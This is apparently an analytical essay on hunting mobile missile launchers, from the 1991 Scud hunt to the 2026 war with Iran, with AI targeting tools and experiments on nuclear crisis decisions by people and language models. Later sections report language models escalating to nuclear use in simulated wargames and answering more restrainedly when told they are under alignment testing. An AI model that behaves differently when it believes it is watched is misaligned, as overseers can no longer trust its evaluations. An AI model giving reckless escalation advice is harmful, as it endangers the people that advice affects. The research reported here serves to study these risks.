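Iraq began firing modified Soviet Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in January 1991. The missiles were too inaccurate to have much military effect. But the United States feared that Israel would retaliate and that Arab states would then leave the coalition fighting Iraq, so it put great effort into hunting the launchers. Air Force Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* gives a total of 2,493 flights against Scud targets. The coalition also controlled the air. *Operation Desert Storm*, an evaluation by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, reports that the Iraqi air force offered almost no opposition and that Iraq used few or no electronic countermeasures.

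The RAND study *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* explains why this was not enough. On the first night, coalition aircraft bombed fixed launch sites that turned out to be decoys. Iraq fired only from mobile launchers, which it had already dispersed. The crews hid in gullies and culverts and under highway bridges, and disguised support vehicles as civilian buses. Coalition planners also did not know that Iraqi crews had cut the time needed to set up and fire a Scud to less than 30 minutes, from the up to 90 minutes that Soviet crews took.

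Commanders could rarely find a launcher before it fired, so they kept aircraft circling over likely launch areas to catch it afterwards. Pilots saw mobile launchers on 42 occasions but could aim well enough to release weapons on only eight. On radar and infrared sensors, a launcher looked almost the same as any other truck. It could also drive five miles in ten minutes, which left an aircraft with about 200 square kilometres to search. American and British special forces joined the hunt on the ground, although the American commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, had seen little point in searching 75,000 square kilometres of western Iraq for "nine, maybe ten trucks."

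Iraq fired an average of five Scuds a day in the first 10 days of the 1991 Gulf War and one a day in the last 33, according to the U.S. Department of Defense (1996). American commanders announced that aircraft had destroyed 16 mobile launchers. Iraq said none had been destroyed, and a Pentagon spokesman later conceded that the damage "was less than we previously thought," *Time* reported. United Nations inspectors found no hard evidence that air attacks had destroyed a single mobile launcher, according to *Air Force Magazine*'s "Scud War, Round Three." Many of the supposed launchers were fuel trucks or similar vehicles.

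The attackers may have destroyed few launchers or none, although the lack of hard evidence does not prove that every launcher survived. Iraq's rate of fire still fell by 80 per cent. Crews that had to spend most of their time hiding had less time to fire, and Iraq may also have been saving missiles.

### Whether nuclear forces are easier to find

Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green think that scholars have relied too much on this failure. In 1991, coalition leaders had not expected Iraq to get its mobile launchers into action and had little time to learn how the crews operated. American intelligence watches nuclear forces much more closely in peacetime, as Wu also noted of China's. A president considering a nuclear strike would also have far more at stake than in 1991, when the concern was keeping Israel out of the war. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Long and Green argue that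 the United States had important successes in tracking both submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War.

A review published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, quotes their main claim that American intelligence for counterforce was "far better than most knowledgeable experts have believed." The reviewer takes this to mean that a lack of intelligence is no obstacle to a pre-emptive strike. That goes too far, because intelligence could be much better than experts believed and still miss five launchers out of 100.

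Long and Green are still right that Iraq is a poor comparison. Israel had prepared for years to attack Iran's missile force, so its campaigns there are a better test of what patient intelligence work can achieve.

### June 2025

Two attacks in June 2025 relied on such preparation. In Operation Spider Web, which Ukraine's security service had planned for 18 months, small drones flew out of cargo trucks near Russian airfields and attacked bombers parked on them. CSIS puts the number of aircraft hit at 40 and cites experts who think Ukraine may have damaged or destroyed up to 70 per cent of Russia's operational strategic bombers. That percentage is high partly because it excludes the many Russian bombers that were not fit to fly. Kristensen and Korda still listed 60 Russian bombers in January 2026.

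Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers showed that a state can lose part of its nuclear force to cheap weapons launched from inside its own territory. But Ukraine did not have to search for the bombers, because anyone with satellite images could see them. The attack did not affect Russia's submarines or mobile missiles.

Israel's Operation Rising Lion came closer to a launcher hunt. Israeli agents had infiltrated Iran's military and smuggled drones into the country, and aircraft attacked launchers and storage sites. Iran fired 150 ballistic missiles in its first two waves and only tens in later waves. Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's total, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles.

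If the 120 launchers Iran lost were a third of its total, it had about 240 left. Eight months later, in the first week of the next war, Israel claimed to have destroyed more than 300, and analysts thought that 100 to 200 remained. By these figures, Iran started that war with at least 400. Either it had added about 160 launchers in eight months, more than it had lost, or at least one of these figures was wrong.

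### How the 2026 hunt worked

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and bombed it for 38 days, until a ceasefire on 7 April. *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews*, a Financial Times report from early March carried by the Irish Times, reports that Iran kept many launchers in tunnels under mountains, where crews could load and program a missile in about an hour without exposing themselves. They then had to drive out, raise the missile and fire. This took as little as 10 minutes at a prepared site and up to 30 minutes longer on a roadside or in a field.

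Israel had already destroyed the air defences around many of these bases in 2025, so drones could wait above the tunnel entrances and strike launchers as they came out. The attackers collapsed some entrances, apparently to force crews to use the few that the drones were watching. If a crew managed to fire, satellites detected the heat of the launch and passed the position to aircraft and missile units. Iran also hid some launchers in barns, in thickets and under bridges, but trucks had to bring them new missiles, and those trips could reveal the hiding places.

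Iran's missile fire fell very quickly. On 4 March, General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that its ballistic missile launches were down 86 per cent from the first day, the U.S. Department of War (2026) reported. AFP's *Iran ballistic missiles fired are down 86 percent* (2026) adds that they fell 23 per cent in the last 24 hours, so they were already down by about 82 per cent the day before. The first day was probably an unusually high starting point, since Iran could use launchers it had prepared in advance.

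The decline then slowed. By 12 March, Iran was still firing about 21 ballistic missiles a day at targets in the Gulf, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report. The Israeli military's estimate of the share of launchers destroyed had risen only from 60 per cent to about two-thirds in a week. If the attackers had destroyed 60 per cent of the remaining launchers that week, the total would have reached 84 per cent. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment thought Iran might be saving its launchers by firing less and relying more on drones.

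### How many launchers Iran lost

Two newspaper reports in May contradicted the wartime claims. The Washington Post's report appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump’s Hormuz blockade for months* (2026), and the New York Times's report appeared in Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026). The table compares their figures with the earlier ones.

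| Date in 2026 | Who gave the figure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Israel | More than 300 launchers destroyed |
| 12 March | Israeli military | About two-thirds of launchers destroyed |
| Mid-March | Two Western assessments | 60% of launchers destroyed |
| Early April | US intelligence | More than half of launchers intact |
| 6 May | President Trump | 18 or 19% of missiles left |
| 7 May | Unnamed US official | About 75% of mobile launchers and 70% of missiles left |
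| 13 May | US intelligence, according to unnamed officials | About 70% of mobile launchers and 70% of missiles left |

The Post attributed the 75 per cent figure to a US official, though people often attribute it to the CIA. The figure appeared in an article about a CIA analysis of how long Iran could withstand a naval blockade. That analysis also found that Iran still had significant missile capabilities.

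Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign as head of US Central Command, rejected the published estimates. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported that he told a senator, "The numbers I've seen in open source are not accurate." In the same hearing he said that Iran kept "a very moderate, if not small, capability" to strike its neighbours, according to Air Force Times' *Iran military threat is diminished but not eliminated, CENTCOM chief says* (2026).

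Analysts' early figures imply that Iran had about 450 launchers before the war. If it kept 70 to 75 per cent of them, it lost between about 110 and 135. Israel claimed to have destroyed more than 300, so some 165 to 190 of the launchers it counted as destroyed would have been usable or recoverable in May.

Burial probably accounts for many of these. The New York Times reported that American commanders had few bunker-busting bombs and wanted to save some for possible wars with China or North Korea, so they sealed many tunnel entrances instead of destroying the sites. By early May, Iran had regained at least partial use of about 90 per cent of its underground missile sites. An analyst could reasonably count a launcher behind a collapsed entrance as out of action in March, because it could not fire, and as part of the surviving force in May, after Iran had dug it out.

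Other launchers may never have been hit. An air force that destroys a decoy or a fuel truck can count it as a launcher, as happened in 1991. Iran also repaired equipment, though the official quoted by the Post mentioned repairs to missiles, not launchers.

The fall in launches looked like proof of destruction because surviving launchers were firing less often. The number of missiles fired each day depends on how many launchers survive and how often each one fires. If a quarter of Iran's launchers were gone and the rest fired only a fifth as often as on the first day, launches would fall by 85 per cent (0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15). That is almost exactly the drop Caine reported, and it fits the May estimates. Destroying 85 per cent of the launchers would have produced the same drop if the rest had kept firing at their first-day rate.

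The May figures deserve more weight than the March ones because analysts had several more weeks of evidence, including satellite images taken after the bombing stopped. But the May figures come from unnamed officials, and the commander of the campaign disputes them. The real losses could lie between the two sets of figures.

### The dispute since May

The war has continued on and off. Gizmodo's *Using Grok to Bomb Iran* gives 15 June as the date of the memorandum meant to end it. By 17 July, American forces had carried out new strikes seven nights in a row, according to CENTCOM (2026). Later that month, Cooper advised stopping the strikes.

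Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026) reported that Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets around the Strait of Hormuz was mostly exhausted. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) repeats the claim but applies it to Iran as a whole. Cooper also said that 20 per cent of the targets designated for the main campaign had never been struck. Many of the remaining targets are hard to hit. The EurAsian Times' *U.S. Draws Up New Iran “Hit List”* (2026) reported in May that a new American list included dispersed mobile launchers and underground sites.

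The latest estimates cover Iran's missiles but not its launchers. In November, American officials told the Wall Street Journal that Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles. World Israel News' *Iran has 2,500 ballistic missiles in arsenal, US intel believes* (2026) reports that US intelligence agencies have low confidence in this range. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, said such estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*.

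The published numbers are also inconsistent. *Iran producing 50 ballistic missiles monthly, has stockpile of 1,700 missiles* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports Bloomberg's figures of about 2,500 missiles before the war, at least 2,200 fired since it began, and at least 1,700 left. Iran was building about 50 a month, half its pre-war rate. Even if it had kept building 100 a month throughout the war and lost none to bombing, it would have had only about 1,150 left. Iran most likely started with many more missiles than Israel thought, in which case every percentage based on the pre-war total is also doubtful.

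*Iran races to rebuild missile arsenal* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) describes satellite images of new tunnelling and underground construction at three Iranian military sites. In late November, O'Connor wrote that Iran was still striking American forces in the region.

### What AI did in the war

The main AI system that officials have discussed is the Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir. It combines intelligence from many sources on one map. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson compares it to "Google Earth for war," with details such as each object's coordinates and whether it is friendly or hostile. On the first day, Maven used satellite images, drone video, intercepted messages and more than 150 other sources to produce over 1,000 strike options, according to NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026).

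Senior American officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons, Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports. Cooper was less specific. In a video quoted in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), he said that AI tools had cut tasks from hours or days to seconds and that people would always decide what to shoot. He named no system. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command also used Claude, a language model made by the company Anthropic, for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios," according to Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*

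These tools probably sped up planning a great deal. Palantir's own chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months, while one person had now planned twice as many in two weeks. That would make each planner at least 1,200 times as productive, which is hard to believe without knowing how much other people had prepared beforehand.

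Planning strikes quickly is different from finding hidden launchers. O'Connor reports that the attackers struck 13,000 targets in the first month. In April, the White House said American forces had struck more than 450 ballistic missile targets. If both figures are right, only about one target in 29 belonged to the ballistic missile force, and some of those would have been factories or storage sites. The officials described target selection in general, so their statements do not show how many mobile launchers Maven helped to find.

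Other causes explain much of the early success against launchers. The table lists them separately, with an assessment of whether each would be available in a disarming strike on Russia or China.

| Cause | Role in the hunt for Iran's launchers | Against Russia or China |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the air | Drones waited over tunnel entrances and struck almost at once | Very doubtful |
| Known bases | Attackers watched entrances and collapsed some of them | Yes, for garrisons and many tunnels |
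| Human agents | Israel smuggled drones into Iran before the 2025 attack | Possible, but over a much larger area |
| Detection of launches | Satellites located crews that had just fired | Yes, but too late |
| AI | Sorted intelligence, ranked targets and helped choose weapons | Yes |

Control of the air mattered most because it let drones stay overhead. In 1991, pilots who saw a launcher usually could not aim at it in time, but by 2026 a drone could already be watching a tunnel entrance when the launcher came out. An operator can notice a 20-metre vehicle leaving a tunnel without software, although software could help one operator watch many entrances. Air control and launcher losses also reinforced each other. According to Fox News' *‘We honor their sacrifice’* (2026), Caine said that the fall in Iranian fire had helped American forces establish "localized air superiority" along the southern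 coast.

Weapons were often the weakest step in the detection chain. The attackers did not strike a fifth of their designated targets and had too few bunker-busting bombs for the tunnels they had already found. A better detector would not have solved either problem. It might have helped more against the launchers hidden in barns and thickets, where the public evidence about AI is thinnest.

The war also produced evidence of serious errors. On the first day, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab, killing 156 civilians, including 120 children, by O'Connor's figures, though other counts differ. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths, and reliance on Palantir's system. If so, a fast planning system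 passed on an old mistake about a fixed building, and information about a mobile launcher can go out of date in minutes.

Another reported error involved a nuclear-armed state. Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*, an Arabic summary of O'Connor's article, cites a CNN report from September about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. Intelligence produced with AI had led American officials to believe, wrongly, that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. They discovered the mistake only after moving forces to compel a search of the ship, and one source said the incident had nearly started a war. This account is third-hand and concerns cargo rather than missiles. But people who worry about opaque systems expect this kind of mistake, in which military forces move on a confident but false assessment before anyone catches it.

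### Fewer launches and fewer launchers

An air campaign can sharply reduce missile fire without destroying most of the launchers. In Iraq, fire fell by 80 per cent with no confirmed losses of mobile launchers. In Iran, it fell by about 90 per cent, although perhaps three-quarters of the launchers survived. This helped the attackers, because every missile Iran did not fire spared a city or a base. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear state gains much less from a temporary lull in fire, because each surviving launcher could still destroy a city later.

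Iranian crews also had a good reason to wait, because a launcher that stayed hidden could fire the following week. In a nuclear war, the fear that kept Iran's launchers in their tunnels could have the opposite effect, because a crew that believed it was about to lose its missile would have a reason to fire at once, if its orders allowed.

Time was another advantage for the attackers in Iran. Israel estimated that they destroyed 60 per cent of the launchers in roughly the first week. At a steady rate, that is about 12 per cent of the surviving launchers a day, or 0.3 per cent in the half-hour that an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. A nuclear attacker would do much better, because it would strike every known garrison at once and each warhead could destroy a launcher from kilometres away. It would also have plenty of weapons powerful enough to wreck tunnels. But it would still need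 to know roughly where each dispersed launcher was, and it could not spend weeks waiting for crews to come out.

Much of what worked in 1991 and 2026 depended on launchers exposing themselves repeatedly, because crews had to fire, hide, collect another missile and fire again. A nuclear launcher already carries its missile and may need to fire only once, so catching it after the launch would be useless. Drones also could not wait above Chinese tunnels unless the United States controlled the air.

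Trapping launchers underground is not enough to remove the threat of retaliation, because delayed retaliation can still deter and the other side might dig the launchers out. Iran reopened most of its underground sites within about a month of the ceasefire. Digging would be much harder after a nuclear attack, with fallout on the ground and perhaps more warheads on the way, but the attacker would still have to destroy or guard every entrance until the other side surrendered.

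Even by Israel's figures, a third of Iran's launchers survived two weeks of bombing. At that rate, 33 of 100 nuclear launchers would survive, and at the rate in the American estimates from May, 70 to 75 would. Iran had lost most of its air defences by then, so Russian and Chinese crews should find it easier to hide than Iranian crews did.

Attackers' difficulty in counting the missiles they have destroyed may be the more dangerous problem. In May, President Trump said that Iran had 18 or 19 per cent of its missiles left, while an official in his government put the figure at about 70 per cent. Trump may have been speaking for effect, since intelligence analysts had sent the White House a gloomier assessment that week. A president who believed such a low figure before a nuclear attack would expect far less retaliation than the country would suffer.

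Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on preventing civilian deaths, told O'Connor that the biggest risk with military AI is that nobody may check its answers afterwards. This risk also applies to launcher hunts. Militaries will use records from Iran to estimate how well their detectors work and to train new ones. If those records label burned-out fuel trucks as launchers, the test scores will be too high and the new detectors will learn to identify fuel trucks as launchers.

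## Experiments with decision-makers and language models

The wars in Iraq and Iran showed how hard it is to find launchers, but not what a leader would do if told that software had found them. Researchers have tried to study such decisions by putting people and language models into simulated crises. Most of these experiments concern machines that launch weapons or advise leaders rather than machines that find launchers, so they provide more evidence about confidence than about detection.

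### A nuclear threat with no human decision

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked people in Britain how they would respond if Russia invaded Estonia in 2030. Every respondent first read a version in which Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there but did not mention nuclear weapons. In the next version, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision, and others that AI would launch the weapon automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected the attack. Both texts said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

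A leader who hands a nuclear decision to a computer gives up control of it, which might make a suicidal threat easier to believe. The idea comes from Schelling's account of the game of chicken, in which a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve.

Schwartz and Horowitz measured credibility by asking respondents for the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning. They measured effectiveness by asking how strongly respondents supported or opposed ignoring the warning.

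Their first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the public. On average, respondents put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin controlled it. The share who strongly opposed ignoring the warning was also higher, at 20 per cent compared with 10.9 per cent. For a second study, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, they removed a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. The difference in willingness to back down in the first study may therefore have depended on unusually strong wording.

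In the third study, conducted in October 2024, 117 members of parliament each read all three versions. The table gives their average answers. A higher number in the third column means more opposition to ignoring Russia's warning.

| Threat | Chance of nuclear use if NATO ignores it | Opposition to ignoring it (seven-point scale) | Chance of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 34.3% | 2.5 | – |
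| Explicit, Putin decides | 38.5% | 2.8 | 26.3% |
| Explicit, automated | 39.1% | 3.0 | 28.2% |

The MPs did not find the automated threat significantly more credible, but they were slightly more inclined to back down. Automation raised their opposition by 0.18 points, less than half the 0.39-point increase from making the nuclear threat explicit. When Schwartz and Horowitz counted only whether an MP supported ignoring the warning, automation lowered support by about nine percentage points, or roughly 10 of the 117 MPs.

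In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call changes of nine to 13 points "meaningful but modest". They begin by saying that automation made the threats both more credible and more effective, but later acknowledge that the MPs' answers support only the claim about effectiveness.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two reasons why MPs might back down from an automated threat they found no more believable than a non-automated one. They may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer. They may also have thought voters would forgive them more easily for giving in to something so unfamiliar. In the first public study, credibility accounted for only about a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to back down, which also suggests that there were other causes.

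### From a survey to a real leader

A survey respondent who misjudges Russia suffers no consequences. A prime minister would have advisers, allies to consult and more options than supporting or opposing one kind of attack. The scenario also leaves out the hardest part of the problem by telling respondents that the automated system exists and is switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a real government would struggle to confirm this. Russia would not share the program's source code, and if automated threats work, it has a reason to bluff.

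MPs are better stand-ins for leaders than the general public, though most will never take part in a nuclear decision. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 paired experiments in which elites and the public responded in the same direction more than 98 per cent of the time. But other studies have found relatively large gaps on nuclear questions, and there was one here too. A majority of the public thought Russia would probably carry out an explicit threat, while the MPs put the chance at about 40 per cent. The experiments are better evidence of the direction in which automation shifts opinion than of how much it would influence a cabinet.

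In this scenario, software decides when to launch, and nobody is searching for hidden missiles. Russia has the same weapons in every version, so the experiment can show that beliefs about a machine affect people's willingness to act even when the forces have not changed. This is part of the argument about opaque systems. Here, those beliefs made people more cautious. Believing that a detector had found every enemy launcher could make people less cautious because an attack would look safe, but testing that would take a different experiment.

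### Trust in a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer too much and stop questioning what it recommends. During the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided the computer was wrong and did not report the warning to his superiors. The worry is that the next officer in his position would believe the computer. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published a study of automation bias in national security decisions in 2024.

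Schwartz and Horowitz asked people how much they trusted the machine, which does not measure automation bias directly. A direct measure requires giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. The public in the first study thought accidental nuclear use was about 13 points more likely with an automated system, while the MPs saw no significant difference. Schwartz and Horowitz also cite a 2021 survey of 85 experts, a large majority of whom thought that technologies such as AI increase the risk of unintended nuclear escalation.

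These answers show little blind faith in machines, at least among the public and the experts. But someone who calls such systems unreliable in a survey might still accept an alarm in a command post with only minutes to check it, especially if the system has been right every day for years.

### A wargame with a weakened nuclear force

To test the argument about detection directly, experimenters would tell players that software had located some share of the enemy's launchers. They could then vary that share and how reliable the figure was. The closest experiment that Schwartz and Horowitz describe is a series of wargames by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, published in 2023. The players included military officers, government officials and academics from around the world. Some groups could exploit a flaw in the computer networks of the enemy's nuclear command and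 control.

Many of these groups used it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with a cyber weapon of this kind also launched a nuclear attack. Most groups therefore did not launch one, even with an apparent advantage. But a rival might find those percentages alarming. In the earlier example of two states that each had a 90 per cent chance of disarming the other, believing there was an 11 per cent chance of being attacked was enough to make striking first look better than waiting.

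Disabling a command system is only partly comparable to detecting missiles. It may delay or prevent an order to retaliate, but the missiles survive and the defender might restore contact with them. Finding the missiles would let an attacker destroy them. Players in a game also know that no one will die, which probably makes some of them bolder than a president would be.

### Language models as national leaders

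Researchers can use language models to simulate the same crisis hundreds of times at little cost. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had several models act as military or foreign policy decision-makers for invented countries, choosing among actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all the models escalated early in the game. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and most models rarely chose violent or nuclear action. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) write in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that the escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

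The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis with no nuclear options. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with the details of the scenario. These results are a reason not to treat a model's choices as a forecast of what people would do.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a more recent and much more detailed simulation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, the model playing each leader predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

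Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a slightly lower level of escalation, and the program raised it at random to simulate an accident.

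### How the game rewarded escalation

These rates depend heavily on the rules. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession would therefore lose territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much, which makes the absence of concessions less surprising. A threat to destroy cities also counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The models did not see the numerical values of the actions, but they could see the territory change hands.

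The instructions pushed in the same direction. In one scenario, the model read that its government faced destruction and that "all options must be considered". The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and willing to take risks, which gave a model in that role a reason to behave recklessly.

The 95 per cent figure may also overstate deliberate nuclear use, because it appears to include every choice at or above tactical use on Payne's scale, and two of the higher levels are threats rather than strikes. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and some may have turned a threat into a strike.

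Payne replies that the instructions cannot explain everything, because models given the same ones behaved very differently. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a dispute over alliances, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear use. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in all eight of its games with a deadline and in one of its six games without one. These results are good evidence that models differ and that the same model can change sharply with its situation, but they are a weak guide to how often any of them would choose nuclear weapons in a game that rewarded compromise. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

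One of Payne's scenarios comes close to the problem of exposed nuclear forces. Payne told each model that its opponent might launch a nuclear attack within hours and that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. This is Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, without the secure second-strike capability that would reduce it. Two of the three all-out wars happened in this scenario, including the one Gemini chose, which began by the fourth turn. In another game with the same instructions, Claude reasoned that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. Payne did not run the same crisis with both forces safe from a first strike, so the games cannot show how much the danger of one contributed to escalation.

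### The same question asked five times

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, instead put multiple-choice questions to eight models, with no opponent and no score. In each of the 76 escalation scenarios, the model advised a named, real nuclear-armed state and had five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. The models answered each version of a scenario five times, with the options in random order. The scenarios and further questions on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons produced about 380,000 answers.

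The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers on escalation, depending on the model. None chose nuclear use more than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

Part of the gap between this result and Payne's 95 per cent comes from what each study counts. Payne's games contained about 31 decisions on average, and a game counted towards the 95 per cent if either side made a single nuclear strike. If every decision carried a 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, the highest rate that Jensen and colleagues found, about 45 per cent of such games would include at least one nuclear strike. Payne's rules and instructions, and the differences between the models tested, could account for the rest of the gap.

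The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek-V3.2, this happened on 42 per cent of the questions. An officer who asked such a model only once could receive advice to threaten nuclear war, when asking again could produce non-nuclear advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

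The choice of country mattered more than alarming language. The average rate of nuclear threats or use was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and about 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, but by about four points or less for the other models. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences between countries bias, because some real states threaten nuclear use earlier than others. No human experts answered the same questions, so nobody can tell from the results whether a rate of 8 or 23 per cent is high.

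### From test prompts to military use

None of these researchers proposes giving a language model control of nuclear weapons. A more realistic concern is that commanders will take advice from one, since American commanders reportedly used Claude in the war against Iran. Jensen and colleagues warn that a military system, with its own instructions, documents and software tools, might behave differently from the models they tested. Its answers could also include a request for more information or a suggestion to send the enemy a private message, which their multiple-choice questions did not allow.

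Models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding a sentence describing the question as a test of their alignment with human values lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. A military that openly tested a model for restraint could therefore overestimate how restrained the model's advice would be in use.

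Chupilkin's scenario described a non-nuclear war, but what influenced the models' answers also matters for a disarming strike. The scenario varied the probability of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Without the added sentence, the probability of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models. In a nuclear crisis, that probability would depend partly on how many enemy launchers a detector appeared to have found. If the detector were overconfident, a language model that gave success so much weight could recommend an attack because of the detector's error.

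## How nuclear-armed states have reacted

Governments know more than outsiders about the weaknesses of their own forces, and changing those forces is expensive, so the changes they make are evidence of what they fear. No nuclear-armed state is known to have given up hiding its weapons because of AI. China and Russia have changed their forces a great deal in the past decade, but mainly in response to American missile defences and accurate weapons. The clearest signs that a state fears AI detection are in recent writings by Chinese military researchers, but China's leaders had decided the scale of its build-up years earlier.

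### Soviet mobile missiles and submarine bastions

The Soviet Union began deploying Topol, a truck-mounted intercontinental missile, in 1985 and a rail-based missile about two years later, as American warheads were becoming accurate enough to destroy silos. Mobility protects a missile only if the enemy cannot find it, so these deployments suggest that Soviet planners feared American accuracy but still trusted concealment.

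The Soviet navy's move of its missile submarines into bastions, the protected waters near home, is better evidence of a fear of detection. The longer range of new missiles might explain the move by itself, but not why the navy used so many other vessels and aircraft to guard the submarines. Guarding them this heavily would have been a waste if Soviet commanders had thought they were impossible to find.

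### A computer estimate of Soviet weakness

In the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, built a computer model called VRYaN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". According to a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015, the program combined about 40,000 weighted pieces of data on military, economic and political strength, and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The KGB considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 per cent and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the figure had reportedly fallen to 45.

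Moscow reasoned that a United States with a large enough lead might attack without warning. From 1981, it told its intelligence officers abroad to look for signs of preparation, such as lights burning late in defence ministries or unusual efforts to collect blood. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues reported signs they did not believe in, because headquarters had asked for them.

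People chose VRYaN's weights by hand instead of training it on data. Its main fault was that it measured relative strength, which is weak evidence of a plan to attack, and not that it was opaque. A modern program trained on reports like Gordievsky's would have a similar problem, because its data would reflect what headquarters already feared. The Soviet Union did not attack when VRYaN's score was 45 per cent, and historians still disagree about how frightened its leaders were. The KGB also had an interest in exaggerating the danger.

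### The false alarm of September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. It gave the alarm its highest reliability rating. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false, although he later said he had been only about 50 per cent sure.

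Petrov relied on information that the computer did not provide. He thought the United States would start a nuclear war with hundreds of missiles rather than five. He knew that the satellite system was new and had faults. Ground radars, which could detect missiles only later in their flight, did not confirm the launch.

The case shows that a person can override a machine's high-confidence warning, but not how often people would. Petrov was also only one step in the process. If he had reported the alarm as real, senior officers would probably have looked for radar confirmation before advising a launch. The override worked partly because a second kind of sensor existed and the Soviet Union had enough weapons to survive a few minutes' delay.

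### Perimeter

Perimeter, which entered service in 1985, was meant to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed the Soviet leadership. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems, described it to Western researchers after the Cold War, and David Hoffman tells its history in *The Dead Hand* (2009). The system worked in stages:

1. In a crisis, leaders could switch it on.
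2. Sensors then looked for the light, radiation and shock of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
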